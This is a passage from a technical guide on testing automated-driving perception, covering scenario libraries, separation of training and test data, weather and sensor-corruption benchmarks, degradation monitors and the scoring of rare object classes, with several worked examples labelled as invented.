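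The errors are also uneven. The same method scored only 4% on signs, and Embacher and colleagues found that high image resolution helped with small objects. Some searches for medical staff returned ambulances, and a dirty windscreen could be mistaken for fog. A library built from the top results may therefore contain mostly large, typical examples, which are also the easiest for a detector. Embacher and colleagues avoided this bias by having people inspect every frame. A team that can't inspect every frame should inspect at least a random sample.

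### Scoring clips with a vision-language model

A vision-language model can also judge whole clips without a specific query. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate more than 100,000 clips, each 30 seconds long, from recordings that engineers at the self-driving company Motional had already filtered. The model received front-camera images at one frame per second. For each clip, it described the scene and the car's behaviour, identified anything unusual, and gave a score from 1 to 10.

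| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Normal driving |
| 3–4 | Something unusual that did not affect the car |
| 5–6 | Something unusual that made the car adjust |
| 7–8 | Elevated risk, such as strong braking or a hidden hazard |
| 9–10 | Extremely rare, with an imminent collision or similar danger |

Human experts reviewed the clips with scores of 5 or more and confirmed 82% of them. The final dataset has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each, and 0.4% of them scored 9 or 10.

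The 82% is the share of selected clips that deserved selection. Nobody checked the clips with lower scores, so the number of valuable clips that the model rejected is unknown. The model may reject clips that perception tests especially need, because its instructions call for a lower score if a critical object is visible but does not influence the car. If the stack misses a pedestrian at the kerb and the car drives on at the same speed, the clip should get a 3 or 4 under the scoring rules, even though it shows a perception failure. The rule suits nuReasoning's purpose of studying driving decisions, but a perception team should score the scene separately from the car's reaction.

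The scores also reflect only what the input images show. A front camera does not show a cyclist alongside the car, and the frames are one second apart, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres, so an object that appears briefly can fall between two images. People can estimate how many important clips the model missed by reviewing a random sample of those it rejected. If they found 4 important clips in a sample of 1,000, and the model had rejected 80,000 in total, they would estimate that it had missed 320.

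### One complete entry

A recording becomes a test only when it has a description, reference labels and a pass criterion. The invented entry below uses the six-layer model, a scheme from German research projects that describes a scene from the road upwards.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Low sun, pedestrian with bicycle, 017; version 1.2 |
| Layer 1: road | Straight, level two-lane urban street; 50 km/h limit; no marked crossing |
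| Layer 2: roadside | Hedge and lamp posts |
| Layer 3: temporary changes | None |
| Layer 4: moving objects | Adult pushing a bicycle across the street from the right; no other traffic |
| Layer 5: environment | Clear sky, dry road, low sun ahead of the car |
| Layer 6: digital information | No messages from other vehicles or traffic lights |
| ODD tags | Urban street; daylight; dry; low sun; up to 50 km/h |
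| Parameter ranges | Car 30–50 km/h; walking speed 0.8–1.6 m/s; pedestrian steps out 40–70 metres ahead; sun 1–10° above the horizon and up to 10° to either side of the pedestrian; dark or light clothing |
| Sensor data | 20 seconds of raw camera, lidar and radar data; calibration; car's movement; exposure time and gain for every image |
| Reference labels | Separate linked boxes for person and bicycle; person labelled "pedestrian"; positions from lidar, checked by two people; moment of first visibility |
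| Pass criterion | Stable track of the pedestrian at least *v* + *v*²/10 metres ahead, with *v* in metres per second; no later gap over 0.5 seconds; speed estimate persists through label changes |
| Origin | Fleet recording, February 2026; trigger: driver braked while the world model was empty; hazard: camera overexposure |
| Use | Test only; street barred from training data |
| Changes | 1.1 corrected the labels in 14 frames; 1.2 added the sun's position |

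The distance in the pass criterion comes from the earlier stop-sign calculation, but assumes harder braking of 5 m/s². At 50 km/h it is 13.9 + 19.3 = 33 metres.

The original recording is called a concrete scenario because it has one value for each parameter, such as a sun 4° high. The version with ranges is a logical scenario. Engineers can't combine the ranges freely, because the sun's height and its direction relative to the street both depend on the date and time. They also need to check where the sun appears relative to the pedestrian. For a camera 1.3 metres above a level road, the head of a 1.7-metre pedestrian 33 metres away is only 0.7° above the horizon, so a sun 4° high appears well above it. The sun is behind the pedestrian's head only when it is almost setting. Both positions can cause glare, but they may produce quite different images.

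The entry stores exposure settings because areas too bright for the camera's setting turn plain white, which can hide a pedestrian's outline. According to the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association, a camera sets its exposure from the average brightness of part of the previous frame. The recording should therefore begin before the pedestrian appears. Replay can't show whether a different exposure setting would help, because the images were captured with the original one.

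The origin field matters later because clips from a trigger or a search over-represent unusual events. The share of these events in the library therefore doesn't indicate how often they happen on the road.

### Standards and file formats

If one engineer files a scene under "glare" and another files a similar scene under "sunny", a search for either word misses the scenes filed under the other. ISO 34503 reduces this problem with a common structure for describing an ODD, divided into scenery (such as road types), environmental conditions and dynamic elements (such as traffic). ISO 34504 defines categories and tags for scenarios, so an engineer can retrieve every entry in which a pedestrian crosses in front of the car.

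OpenSCENARIO and OpenLABEL are file formats from ASAM, an industry standards body. An OpenSCENARIO file describes how road users move in a simulation and what triggers each action. For example, a pedestrian might step out when the car is 50 metres away. A companion format, OpenDRIVE, usually describes the road. OpenLABEL stores the labels for recorded sensor data, such as boxes around people and bicycles, and can also hold scenario tags. With these formats, a team can change its simulator or labelling supplier without rebuilding the library, but it still has to decide which pass limits to set.

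### Keeping test data separate from training data

At 10 frames a second, consecutive images are nearly identical. If engineers randomly split frames between training and testing, almost every test image has a near copy in the training set, and the test score mostly measures memorization. They should assign each drive entirely to training or to testing.

Separate drives along the same street record the same hedge and lamp posts, so a detector may do well there because it has learned the background. Dividing the map into training and test areas, with a strip of unused road between them, prevents this. Separating the data by time also matters. The released software will encounter future vehicles, road markings and clothing, so the newest recordings are the fairest test.

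Engineers can test for changes in place and time together by training on older recordings from some areas and testing on newer ones from others. To help explain a drop in score, they can also test on older recordings from the test areas, which show the effect of place, and newer recordings from the training areas, which show the effect of time.

Published datasets differ in how they separate training data from test data. Huang and colleagues balanced their training, validation and test sets by scenario type and difficulty. This makes the sets comparable, but balancing alone does not prevent the same street from appearing in more than one. Embacher and colleagues built their test set from the official test portions of the 11 source datasets, so the test images do not appear in the official training portions. They keep the test labels on a private server. The images come from established datasets,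 however, so training data collected from the internet may still include them.

Test data can also leak into training when engineers fix a failure. If the stack fails the low-sun entry, the quickest fix is to add that recording to the training set, but the entry is then useless as a test. Engineers should instead look for similar encounters on other streets and train on those. They should also keep simulated variations of a test recording with the test data.

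### Fixed, varied and hidden tests

A fixed public test lets anyone compare two systems on the same task, but it also lets manufacturers tune their systems to it. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has responded by varying its tests. Palao, Schram and colleagues state in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that the aim is to reward systems that work consistently under realistic variation as well as ideal test conditions.

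Perez, Aparicio and colleagues describe Euro NCAP's procedure in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*. The manufacturer predicts how its car will perform at each combination of speed and impact position, and Euro NCAP verifies a random selection of these predictions. "Robustness layers" change the other road user's speed, starting position or heading, or add darkness and roadside clutter. Further layers cover weather, glare and the other road user's appearance, but for these Euro NCAP often relies on data from public roads instead of track tests.

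Euro NCAP publishes the test procedure in *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) and has a separate bulletin, *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), on how it verifies the layers. Manufacturers can therefore prepare for the whole range of test conditions, but they don't know which points in that range the testers will pick.

Perez and colleagues measured how the track layers affect one production camera and one production radar. The camera's detection rate fell sharply in the dark. Changing the target car's heading also reduced the camera's detection rate beyond 100 metres, although Euro NCAP classes heading as a test of decision and control. The radar was barely affected. These results are evidence that a fixed daylight test can miss a perception weakness, but they cover only two sensors and do not show whether a complete car would have braked.

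They did not vary the target's appearance, because sensors may no longer recognise an altered dummy as a real road user. Kidd and Spivey's trials with reflective strips may have the same problem. Field recordings of real people avoid it, which is a good reason to include them in a manufacturer's own library.

A manufacturer can keep a fixed set of scenarios for comparing software versions and draw new parameter values for the logical scenarios before each release. It can also hold back a hidden set that a separate team runs, reporting only the overall result to the developers. If the score on the fixed set rises from version to version while the score on the hidden set stays flat, the developers are probably tuning to the fixed set. Once they have examined a failure from the hidden set, that scenario should move to the fixed set and a new one should replace it.

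## Testing under changed conditions

A library entry captures the weather, light and equipment of the day it was recorded. To test for distribution shift, engineers have to change one of those conditions and measure the effect. Fog is a useful example because engineers can measure it on the road and add it to recordings.

### One change, raised in steps

Engineers first need to define the shift precisely, for example as "fog, from clear air down to 50 metres of visibility", because "bad weather" is too vague to test. They then need matched data, such as the same car approaching the same stop signs at the same speeds, with and without fog. The software version, labels and matching rules stay fixed, and the harness applies the same encounter limits at each fog density as in clear weather.

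Suppose that 99% of approaches have to pass, and that 500 approaches give these invented results:

| Visibility | Approaches passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 499 | 99.8% |
| 300 m | 498 | 99.6% |
| 200 m | 496 | 99.2% |
| 150 m | 481 | 96.2% |
| 100 m | 405 | 81.0% |
| 50 m | 90 | 18.0% |

The stack stops meeting the requirement at a visibility somewhere between 200 and 150 metres. Engineers can test more visibility levels in that range, or exclude visibility below 200 metres from the ODD. Since every row uses the same approaches, they can also check whether those that passed at 200 metres and failed at 150 share a feature, such as a pale sky behind the sign.

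Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, used much finer steps. They added seven artificial conditions to 100 images and raised the strength by 2.5% of the maximum at a time until the detector's output changed. The strength at that first failure, averaged over all images and conditions, was 71.9% for the Faster R-CNN detector, about 43% for two versions of YOLO and 39.6% for Detectron2.

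The paper treats 70%, the average fog level at which Faster R-CNN first failed, as a limit for safe use. That limit is too generous, because an average of 70% normally means that many images failed at much lower levels. Detectron2's first failures in fog, for example, had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The test also counted only changes from the detector's own output on the clear image as failures, so it could not count an object the detector had already missed in clear weather.

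Pettersen and Zhu tested the strengths in order because it is unclear whether a detector that fails at one strength also fails at every higher one. If it doesn't, a faster search that jumps to the middle of the range could miss an early failure. For the same reason, engineers should keep testing past the first failure rather than assume how the detector performs at higher strengths.

### From a haze level to a visibility distance

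Hawkins applies this kind of test to the stop-sign detector. The selected model meets the required mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. But the haze level is a setting in image software, while weather stations measure fog as a visibility distance. The result can't define an ODD until someone converts the haze level into a visibility distance.

A rough conversion is possible. In uniform fog by day, the contrast between an object and its background shrinks with distance *d*:

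remaining contrast = e^(−α × *d*)

Meteorologists commonly define visibility *V* as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so α is about 3 / *V*. If a haze level of 0.5 blends every pixel equally with a uniform grey, it halves the contrast everywhere. Real fog halves the contrast of a sign at distance *d* when *V* is about 4.3 × *d*, so the same haze level corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres for a sign 80 metres away and about 87 metres for a sign 20 metres away.

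The same setting represents thin fog for distant signs and dense fog for near ones. Since the detector has to find signs up to 80 metres away, the test, interpreted cautiously, covers visibility down to about 350 metres. A better simulation would use each pixel's distance, for example from lidar, so that the same visibility applied to the whole scene.

Hawkins also wants the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The haze curve cannot show whether it does without results from human drivers at the same visibility. If the detector falls short, Hawkins suggests that developers could limit the system to a certain level of fog, but then the car has to recognise when the fog has reached that level.

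### Real changes of weather, country and camera

Recordings of real fog or darkness avoid doubts about whether simulated conditions are realistic, but they are hard to match with comparable recordings in normal conditions. According to *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023), bad-weather datasets usually come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than the large training datasets. If a detector does worse on them, testers cannot tell how much of the drop is due to the weather. ACDC, a dataset of street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, reduces this problem by pairing its images with views of the same places in normal conditions.

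*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of a camera-based detector, FCOS3D, under two real shifts. When trained only on daytime scenes, the detector had a nuScenes detection score of 0.387 by day and 0.085 at night. When trained only on dry scenes, it scored 0.385 in dry weather and 0.320 in rain. The night drives did not repeat the day drives, so different streets and traffic may account for some of the difference, but they are unlikely to explain the whole 78% drop at night.

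The objects themselves can differ between countries. In *Train in Germany, Test in the USA*, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained detectors on driving data from one country and tested them on data from the other. Accuracy fell sharply, mainly because car sizes differed, and a simple correction for average size recovered much of the loss. A test harness should record size and position errors separately from missed objects, since a wrong box size may be much easier to fix than a missed object.

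Hawkins's developers trained the detector on German images, so they also face a change of country. Removing the irrelevant signs does not show how well the detector finds the remaining ones on British roads, where most signs stand on the left and the surroundings look different. Testing this requires British recordings that match the German ones in sign type, distance and weather.

They also recorded with a different camera from the one on the target vehicle. Hawkins accepts this because, according to their specifications, the two cameras have comparable performance and the same resolution. A direct test would mount both cameras on one car and record the same drive, so that the camera is the only large difference between the recordings.

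Mounting position needs its own test because a small change in a camera's angle can cause a large error in estimated distance. Suppose software uses the point where a pedestrian's feet meet a level road to estimate her distance. From a camera 1.3 metres high, feet 40 metres away appear 1.86° below the horizon. If the camera tilts by half a degree and nobody recalibrates it, the software will estimate her distance as about 55 or 32 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. Engineers can increase the tilt in steps of 0.1° to find where position errors exceed the limit.

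### Artificial corruptions and their scores

Artificial corruptions solve the matching problem, because the software adds the corruption to a recording and leaves everything else in it unchanged. Most published tests follow one of four benchmarks. The benchmark by Dong and colleagues covers cameras and lidar. RoboBEV, by Xie and colleagues, mainly tests cameras. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests lidar, and *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests detectors that combine cameras and lidar.

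| Benchmark | Corruptions | Severity levels | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 27, including weather, sensor noise, motion and misalignment | 5 | The fusion model BEVFusion falls from an mAP of 0.685 to an average of 0.610 |
| Xie and colleagues | 8, including darkness, snow, blur and failed cameras | 3 | The camera model BEVFormer (base) keeps 60% of its NDS |
| Kong and colleagues | 8, including fog, wet ground and missing laser beams | 3 | The best detector on nuScenes has 4% less error than the baseline |
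| Beemelmanns and colleagues | 10, including fog, snow and misalignment | 3 | The fusion model CMT keeps 86.5% of its NDS, and DeepInteraction keeps 79.5% |

The first three each include a test set called nuScenes-C, with different contents, so a score "on nuScenes-C" means little without the source.

The robustness formulas are of two kinds. The first compares a model with itself. Xie and colleagues and Kong and colleagues call theirs the resilience rate (RR). For corruption *i* at severity levels *l* = 1 to 3, using NDS,

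RR_*i* = Σ_*l* NDS_*i,l* / (3 × NDS_clean)

The resistance ability of Beemelmanns and colleagues is the same ratio, and the relative corruption error of Dong and colleagues is the share lost instead of the share kept. For BEVFusion it is (0.685 − 0.610) / 0.685, or about 11%. The second kind, the corruption error (CE), compares a model with a baseline model:

CE_*i* = Σ_*l* (1 − NDS_*i,l*) / Σ_*l* (1 − NDS of the baseline_*i,l*)

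Results from RoboBEV show why a harness needs both, along with the raw scores. The detector Sparse4D has an NDS of 0.544 on clean data, compared with 0.422 for the baseline, DETR3D. But Sparse4D keeps 55% of its score under corruption and DETR3D keeps 71%, so both end up at about 0.30. Ranking by resilience alone would also be a mistake, because a weak detector can keep most of its score. The model with the highest resilience among those tested, 77%, had a clean score of only 0.262.

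Averages over corruptions hide the worst cases. BEVFusion's average of 0.610 includes an mAP of 0.27 when the lidar loses part of its field of view. None of these scores is a pass criterion. To support a release decision, the harness should report results for each corruption and severity separately.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer fusion models lose much less accuracy in artificial weather than earlier ones. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports that a light version of its model averages an mAP of 0.631 over Dong and colleagues' corruptions, 0.067 below its clean score. In the weather corruptions, it loses less than 0.03. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.705 on clean data and 0.680 in fog, compared with the 0.541 that BEVFusion scored in fog in 2023.

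Part of that gain may come from familiarity with the test, because Song and colleagues pretrained the image network on driving images with the same 27 types of corruption. On the KITTI version of the benchmark, this pretraining raised average precision for detecting cars in rain from 57% to 87%. It also adapted the network to driving images in general, so the separate effect of seeing the corruptions is unknown.

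Xie and colleagues warn against training on corrupted data when the aim is to measure robustness. When they trained BEVFormer on their own corruptions, its NDS in artificial snow rose from 0.186 to 0.381. The same approach raised FCOS3D's score on real night scenes only from 0.085 to 0.125. The models and conditions differ, but the results suggest that gains on artificial tests can greatly overstate gains on the road. A harness should therefore keep some corruptions out of training, as *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) does by training every model on clean data only.

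Papers are also hard to compare because the tests keep changing. *RESBev* (2026) follows the RoboBEV procedure but uses ten corruptions, three of them deliberate attacks. *Sparse Recovery Bird's-Eye View Model Soup for Robust Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026) introduces another set of corruptions for compact camera detectors. A manufacturer should rerun its older models on any new test before claiming progress.

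### What artificial fog and rain leave out

Severity levels are often arbitrary numbers. Song and colleagues point out that the five levels in their tests do not correspond to physical units such as snowfall or visibility. Beemelmanns and colleagues give approximate units, with fog at 300, 150 and 50 metres of visibility and snow at 5, 35 and 70 millimetres an hour. They also apply the same fog to camera and lidar, which makes their levels more useful for setting an ODD limit.

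The physics of lidar in fog is fairly well understood. In the simulation that Kong and colleagues use, the echo from an object at distance *r* is multiplied by e^(−2α*r*), where α is the fog's attenuation coefficient and the 2 accounts for the light crossing the fog twice. At 50 metres of visibility, α is about 0.06 per metre, so an object 30 metres away returns 2.7% of its normal echo. In a camera image, the same object would keep 17% of its normal contrast. The simulation also calculates the echo from the fog itself. If this is stronger than the object's echo, the simulation moves the lidar point to the position of the fog echo, which can create false objects.

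Images are harder to simulate convincingly. A filter that adds rain streaks usually omits drops on the lens, reflections from the wet road and spray from lorries. Darkening a daytime picture does not add the headlights that would be on at night. Real conditions also occur together, but Kong and colleagues did not test combinations of corruptions.

A higher severity setting for artificial weather can be easier for a detector than a lower one. Pettersen and Zhu found that all four detectors lost confidence abruptly at the weakest level of artificial snow, then regained some as the snow got heavier. In rain, confidence dropped suddenly at about 40% and 60% strength. Every detector reacted at the same points, so the likely cause is the image software. Running several detectors through the same severity levels is an easy way to catch such faults.

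Xie and colleagues checked their corruptions by comparing the distribution of pixel values in the corrupted images with that in real bad-weather images, and found similar trends. This is weak evidence that the corruptions are realistic, because two images can have the same pixel values in different places.

Artificial corruptions are good for finding weaknesses and comparing software versions. To set an ODD limit, engineers can use them to estimate the visibility at which the detector starts to fail, then record real fog around that visibility. In the invented example above, this means recording a few hundred real approaches at visibilities between 250 and 120 metres, which is far less work than recording fog of every density.

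### Degrading one sensor, then all of them

A car with cameras and lidar needs tests in which each type of sensor fails alone and tests in which both fail together. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024) uses 13 such tests for models that build road maps from sensor data. Three degrade only the cameras, four degrade only the lidar, and six degrade both.

Xie and colleagues tested BEVFusion with a single sensor failing. They simulated lidar failure by keeping only the points in a 90° wedge ahead of the car, because the models they tested scored zero with no lidar points.

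| Model | Cameras | Lidar | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | working | working | 0.685 |
| Fusion | black images | working | 0.625 |
| Fusion | working | front 90° only | 0.079 |
| Camera-only version | working | none | 0.356 |
| Lidar-only version | none | working | 0.647 |

With most of the lidar gone, the fusion model does much worse than a model that never had lidar. The objects are still visible in its camera images, but the model has learned to depend on lidar and can't use the images alone. Bad images can also be worse than none. In artificial darkness, BEVFusion's NDS was 0.679, below the 0.693 of its lidar-only version.

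These comparisons suggest a sensible pass criterion: a fusion model with one degraded sensor should do at least as well as a model that uses only the healthy one. Even recent models can fail this test. When lidar lost part of its field of view, the model of Song and colleagues had an mAP of 0.473, while its camera-only version had 0.533.

Fog, snow and dirt can affect several sensors at once, so the single-sensor results understate their effect. When Dong and colleagues added noise to both inputs of a fusion model, Focals Conv, it performed worse than lidar-only models. With artificial snow added to KITTI data, its average precision for cars was 35%, compared with 52% for the best lidar-only models. Robustness also depends on the design of the fusion. CMT, the most robust model that Beemelmanns and colleagues tested, had been trained with randomly missing sensors.

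Misalignment is a separate failure in which both sensors work but place the same object in different positions. A rotation of 1° between camera and lidar shifts a point 50 metres away by about 0.9 metres. BEVFusion's mAP hardly changed when Dong and colleagues added small calibration errors, but the model kept only 70.5% of its NDS when Beemelmanns and colleagues rotated some of the data by up to 3°. Engineers should base the range of test angles on the misalignment they measure in cars after months of use, because a test with smaller errors could miss the problem.

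### Testing the monitor that notices degraded sensing

A detector that fails in dense fog may be acceptable if the car detects the problem early enough and slows down. In Hawkins's design, a monitor rejects images that are too dark, too noisy or from a damaged camera, and a rejection can trigger a safe state. The crashes in the Tesla investigation show how important such a monitor is.

Engineers first have to define when the monitor should raise an alarm. They can do this from the stepped tests, which show the conditions in which the detector no longer meets its requirement. An alarm is missed if the vehicle encounters such conditions and the monitor doesn't warn in time. An alarm is false if the monitor warns when conditions are adequate and remain so.

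The tests for missed alarms should include fog on an empty road, with no vehicle ahead whose disappearance could reveal the problem. The tests for false alarms should include harmless but unusual views, such as a tunnel entrance or a white lorry that fills the image. The false-alarm limit has to be strict because, at 10 frames a second, a monitor that is wrong in 0.1% of clear frames could raise 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring a full second of consistent readings would remove many of them but delay every real warning by a second.

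Whether the car can safely take that second depends on how quickly conditions get worse. Suppose a car travels at 72 km/h (20 m/s) into thickening fog. At first it can detect a stopped vehicle 100 metres away, but this range shrinks by 5 metres every second. With one second to react and braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 20 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 60 metres to stop. The detection range falls to 60 metres after 8 seconds, so the car must be slowing down by then.

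| | Car slows itself | Driver takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond to the alarm (assumed) | 0.5 s | 5 s |
| Latest alarm | 7.5 s | 3 s |
| Latest start of degraded readings, with 1 s to confirm | 6.5 s | 2 s |
| Detection range at that start | 67.5 m | 90 m |

If the car slows itself at a gentle 2 m/s² from the eighth second, its stopping distance shrinks faster than its detection range. A driver needs much more notice, so the monitor has to react while the detection range is still 90 metres, well before the detector fails.

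A harness that scores each frame separately would count that early warning as a false alarm. The harness should instead compare the time of each alarm with the deadline for that encounter. Engineers also need to vary how quickly the fog thickens. If the range fell by 20 metres a second, it would reach 60 metres after 2 seconds, and no warning after the car entered the fog could give the driver 5 seconds. The system would then have to slow the car itself, or use weather reports to avoid the area.

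### Out-of-distribution detectors

A monitor for darkness or noise can detect only the problems its designers listed. An out-of-distribution detector is more general, because it estimates how much an input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when that difference exceeds a threshold. However, unfamiliar inputs are not the same as the inputs on which the perception model fails.

Xie and colleagues found that motion blur changed the distribution of pixel values less than any other corruption they tested, yet DETR3D kept only 63% of its score. Artificial brightness and fog visibly changed the distribution, but DETR3D kept 95% of its score under brightness and 93% under fog. A monitor based on pixel statistics would therefore tend to miss the blur and raise false alarms in bright light.

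The perception model's confidence is another possible signal. In Pettersen and Zhu's tests, average confidence declined gradually in artificial fog, which could give some warning. In artificial darkness, it stayed high until the darkening reached 90% to 95% of its maximum strength, then fell to zero. The high confidence was not misleading, since the detectors kept working for most of that range, but it gave almost no warning of the failure.

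An early complete example is SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency-braking system that Borg, Henriksson and colleagues described in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). It used an autoencoder, which usually reconstructs images poorly if they are unlike its training images. If the detector reported a pedestrian but the image was too unfamiliar, SMIRK did not brake. This can prevent needless braking, but it cannot recover a pedestrian the detector missed, and it can mistakenly reject a correct detection. SMIRK ran only in a simulator with a very narrow ODD, so it shows how to build and document such a monitor but provides little evidence of how one performs on the road.

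Engineers should score an out-of-distribution detector like any other monitor, by missed alarms, false alarms and warning time. They should choose its threshold on one set of shifts and test the detector on others. A detector that is tuned on artificial fog and then misses real snow has probably learned to recognise the fog filter.

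## Testing for rare and unknown objects

An out-of-distribution detector that scores whole images may miss a mattress on the carriageway because the rest of the scene looks ordinary. Such misses can also be hard to see in summary scores, so anyone testing for rare objects first has to consider how the test harness averages its results.

### How averages hide a rare class

Suppose a detector has an average precision (AP) of 0.90 on nine classes and 0.10 on the tenth. Its mean AP (mAP) is (9 × 0.90 + 0.10) / 10 = 0.82, so it looks only slightly weak even though it fails almost completely on one class. Pooling objects from all classes hides failures on rare classes even more. If strollers make up 0.1% of the objects in a test set, missing every one of them lowers overall recall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

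Merging classes has a similar effect. The standard nuScenes benchmark puts adults, children, construction workers and police officers into a single pedestrian class, whose score mostly reflects how well a detector finds adults. Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) scored these groups separately in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*. CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, had an AP of 0.81 for adults and 0.001 for children.

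Merging the wildlife signs in Hawkins's example could hide the same problem. Suppose the test data contain 180 deer signs and 20 toad signs, and the detector finds every deer sign and no toad signs. Recall for the merged class is 90%. The mAP requirement of 0.90 would not reveal the missed toad signs either, because it applies to stop signs. Merging may be reasonable for the car's output if the planner treats all wildlife signs alike, but the test library should keep the original labels. The harness can then report the score and number of encounters for each type of sign, and apply a limit to every class that matters for safety.

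### Three different tests

A stroller is a rare known object, while an armchair on the road is usually an unknown one. The car has to both detect the armchair and respond to it sensibly, and these abilities need separate tests.

| Test | Example | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Rare known object | Stroller at the kerb | The world model contains a stroller in the right place |
| Unknown object | Armchair on the road | The world model contains an obstacle of some kind in the right place |
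| Reaction | Plastic bag or fallen tree in the same lane | The car passes the bag without braking hard and slows down for the tree |

A car that brakes hard for anything unfamiliar could pass the armchair test and still fail the reaction test.

### Finding rare objects that have a class

Research on long-tailed detection uses datasets in which a few classes supply most of the examples. In nuScenes, the most common class has 1,670 times as many labelled objects as the rarest, and in Argoverse 2, another public driving dataset, it has 2,500 times as many. Ma and colleagues divide the 18 nuScenes classes into common (more than 50,000 labelled objects), medium, and rare (fewer than 5,000). A detection is correct if its centre is within a set distance of the object's centre, and average precision (AP) is averaged over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

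Two of the methods below use models trained on internet data. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) combines lidar with an image detector that can search for any object named in words. *SemLT3D* (Vo, Vo and colleagues, 2026) uses only cameras. During training, it brings the detector's description of each object closer to that of CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

| Detector | Sensors | All classes | Common | Medium | Rare |
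|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 0.392 | 0.764 | 0.431 | 0.035 |
| CCF, a general detector from 2026 | Lidar and cameras | 0.471 | 0.798 | 0.562 | 0.092 |
| Yang and colleagues | Lidar and cameras | 0.546 | 0.799 | 0.596 | 0.276 |
| Ma and colleagues | Lidar and cameras | 0.570 | 0.807 | 0.640 | 0.292 |
| StreamPETR | Cameras | 0.270 | 0.533 | 0.285 | 0.032 |
| Vo and colleagues, small image network | Cameras | 0.296 | 0.509 | 0.346 | 0.060 |
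| Vo and colleagues, large image network | Cameras | 0.411 | 0.621 | 0.406 | 0.208 |

CCF and the method of Yang and colleagues score almost the same on common classes, but the latter scores three times as high on rare ones. A test limited to common classes would not distinguish them. Improving results on rare classes can also worsen results on common ones. With the small image network, Vo and colleagues nearly doubled StreamPETR's score on rare classes, but its score on common classes fell from 0.533 to 0.509. Most of their remaining gain came with a larger, pretrained image network. The comparison includes no StreamPETR version with that network, so it is unclear how much their own method contributed to the 0.208.

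On Argoverse 2, which has 26 classes and a range of 150 metres, Vo and colleagues raised mAP from 0.244 to 0.259. Because mAP is an average over all classes, detection of the rare ones may not have improved.

Ma and colleagues' method takes an object's position from a lidar detector. If the lidar and camera disagree, it takes the object's class from a camera detector. When they replaced the camera detector with perfect image labels, the rare-class score rose from 0.292 to 0.736. The lidar detector had therefore already located most of the rare objects, and the losses came mainly from misclassifications and false detections. Testers can run the same substitution in a harness to find out which part of a stack to improve.

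Ma and colleagues' method had an AP of 0.37 for children within 30 metres but only 0.015 for children farther away. The stopping distance at 50 km/h, calculated earlier, is about 33 metres, so a car travelling at that speed must detect a child from beyond 30 metres to stop in time. The low score does not establish that the method misses these children altogether, because reporting a child as an adult also counts as an error.

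### Partial credit for a near class

Ma and colleagues propose a hierarchical AP to separate such errors, using a tree of classes in which child and adult are both kinds of pedestrian, and pedestrian is a kind of object. When the harness scores the class "child", it ignores "child" detections that match an adult instead of counting them as false positives.

Suppose the test data contains three children. The detector labels three objects "child". From most to least confident, these are a child, an adult and another child. It labels the third child "adult". Ordinary AP is (1/1 + 2/3 + 0) / 3 = 0.56. Hierarchical AP leaves out the adult labelled "child", which gives (1/1 + 2/2 + 0) / 3 = 0.67.

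The third child counts as missed in both calculations, even though the world model contains a person in the right place. The metric does not penalize adults reported as children, but it does penalize children reported as adults, although partial credit seems more justified for the second error. This may be why CenterPoint's score for children stayed at 0.001 under the more lenient scoring. For the best fusion method on CenterPoint, the lenient scoring raised the score for children from 0.32 to 0.45 and for construction workers from 0.64 to 0.74, so confusion between related classes was common.

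A simple count for each real object is easier to interpret. The results below are invented.

| What the stack reported for 100 children | Encounters | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 40 | 40% |
| Another kind of pedestrian | 45 | 85% |
| Some other object | 5 | 90% |
| Nothing | 10 | 100% |

The ten children with no report are the most urgent cases. How much credit the system should get for the 45 depends on whether the planner leaves more room for a child than for an adult. The class tree is a poor guide to how much credit to give, because it places a police officer next to an adult, even though a car that confuses the two may ignore an officer's signal to stop.

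### Held-out classes and road anomalies

The easiest way to test for unknown objects is to hold out a known class. For example, engineers train a version of the model without bicycles and check whether it flags bicycles as unfamiliar. They already have the labels, and they can repeat the test with other classes. But they need to remove every training image that contains a bicycle. If they delete only the labels, the model still sees bicycles during training and learns to treat them as background, so the test no longer measures how it responds to an object it has never seen.

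Held-out classes are also an imperfect substitute for real hazards. A bicycle usually appears in normal places at a normal size, unlike an armchair in the middle of a lane. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, criticise tests that reuse minority or unlabelled classes from driving datasets for this reason. The model trained without the held-out class also differs from the one in the car, so its result is evidence about a method more than about a release.

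Anomaly benchmarks use unusual objects instead. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these benchmarks with its own lidar dataset.

| Benchmark | Size | Source of the objects | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes | Test sets of 275 and 1,000 images | Staged on roads in one, pasted into street images in the other | Pixels |
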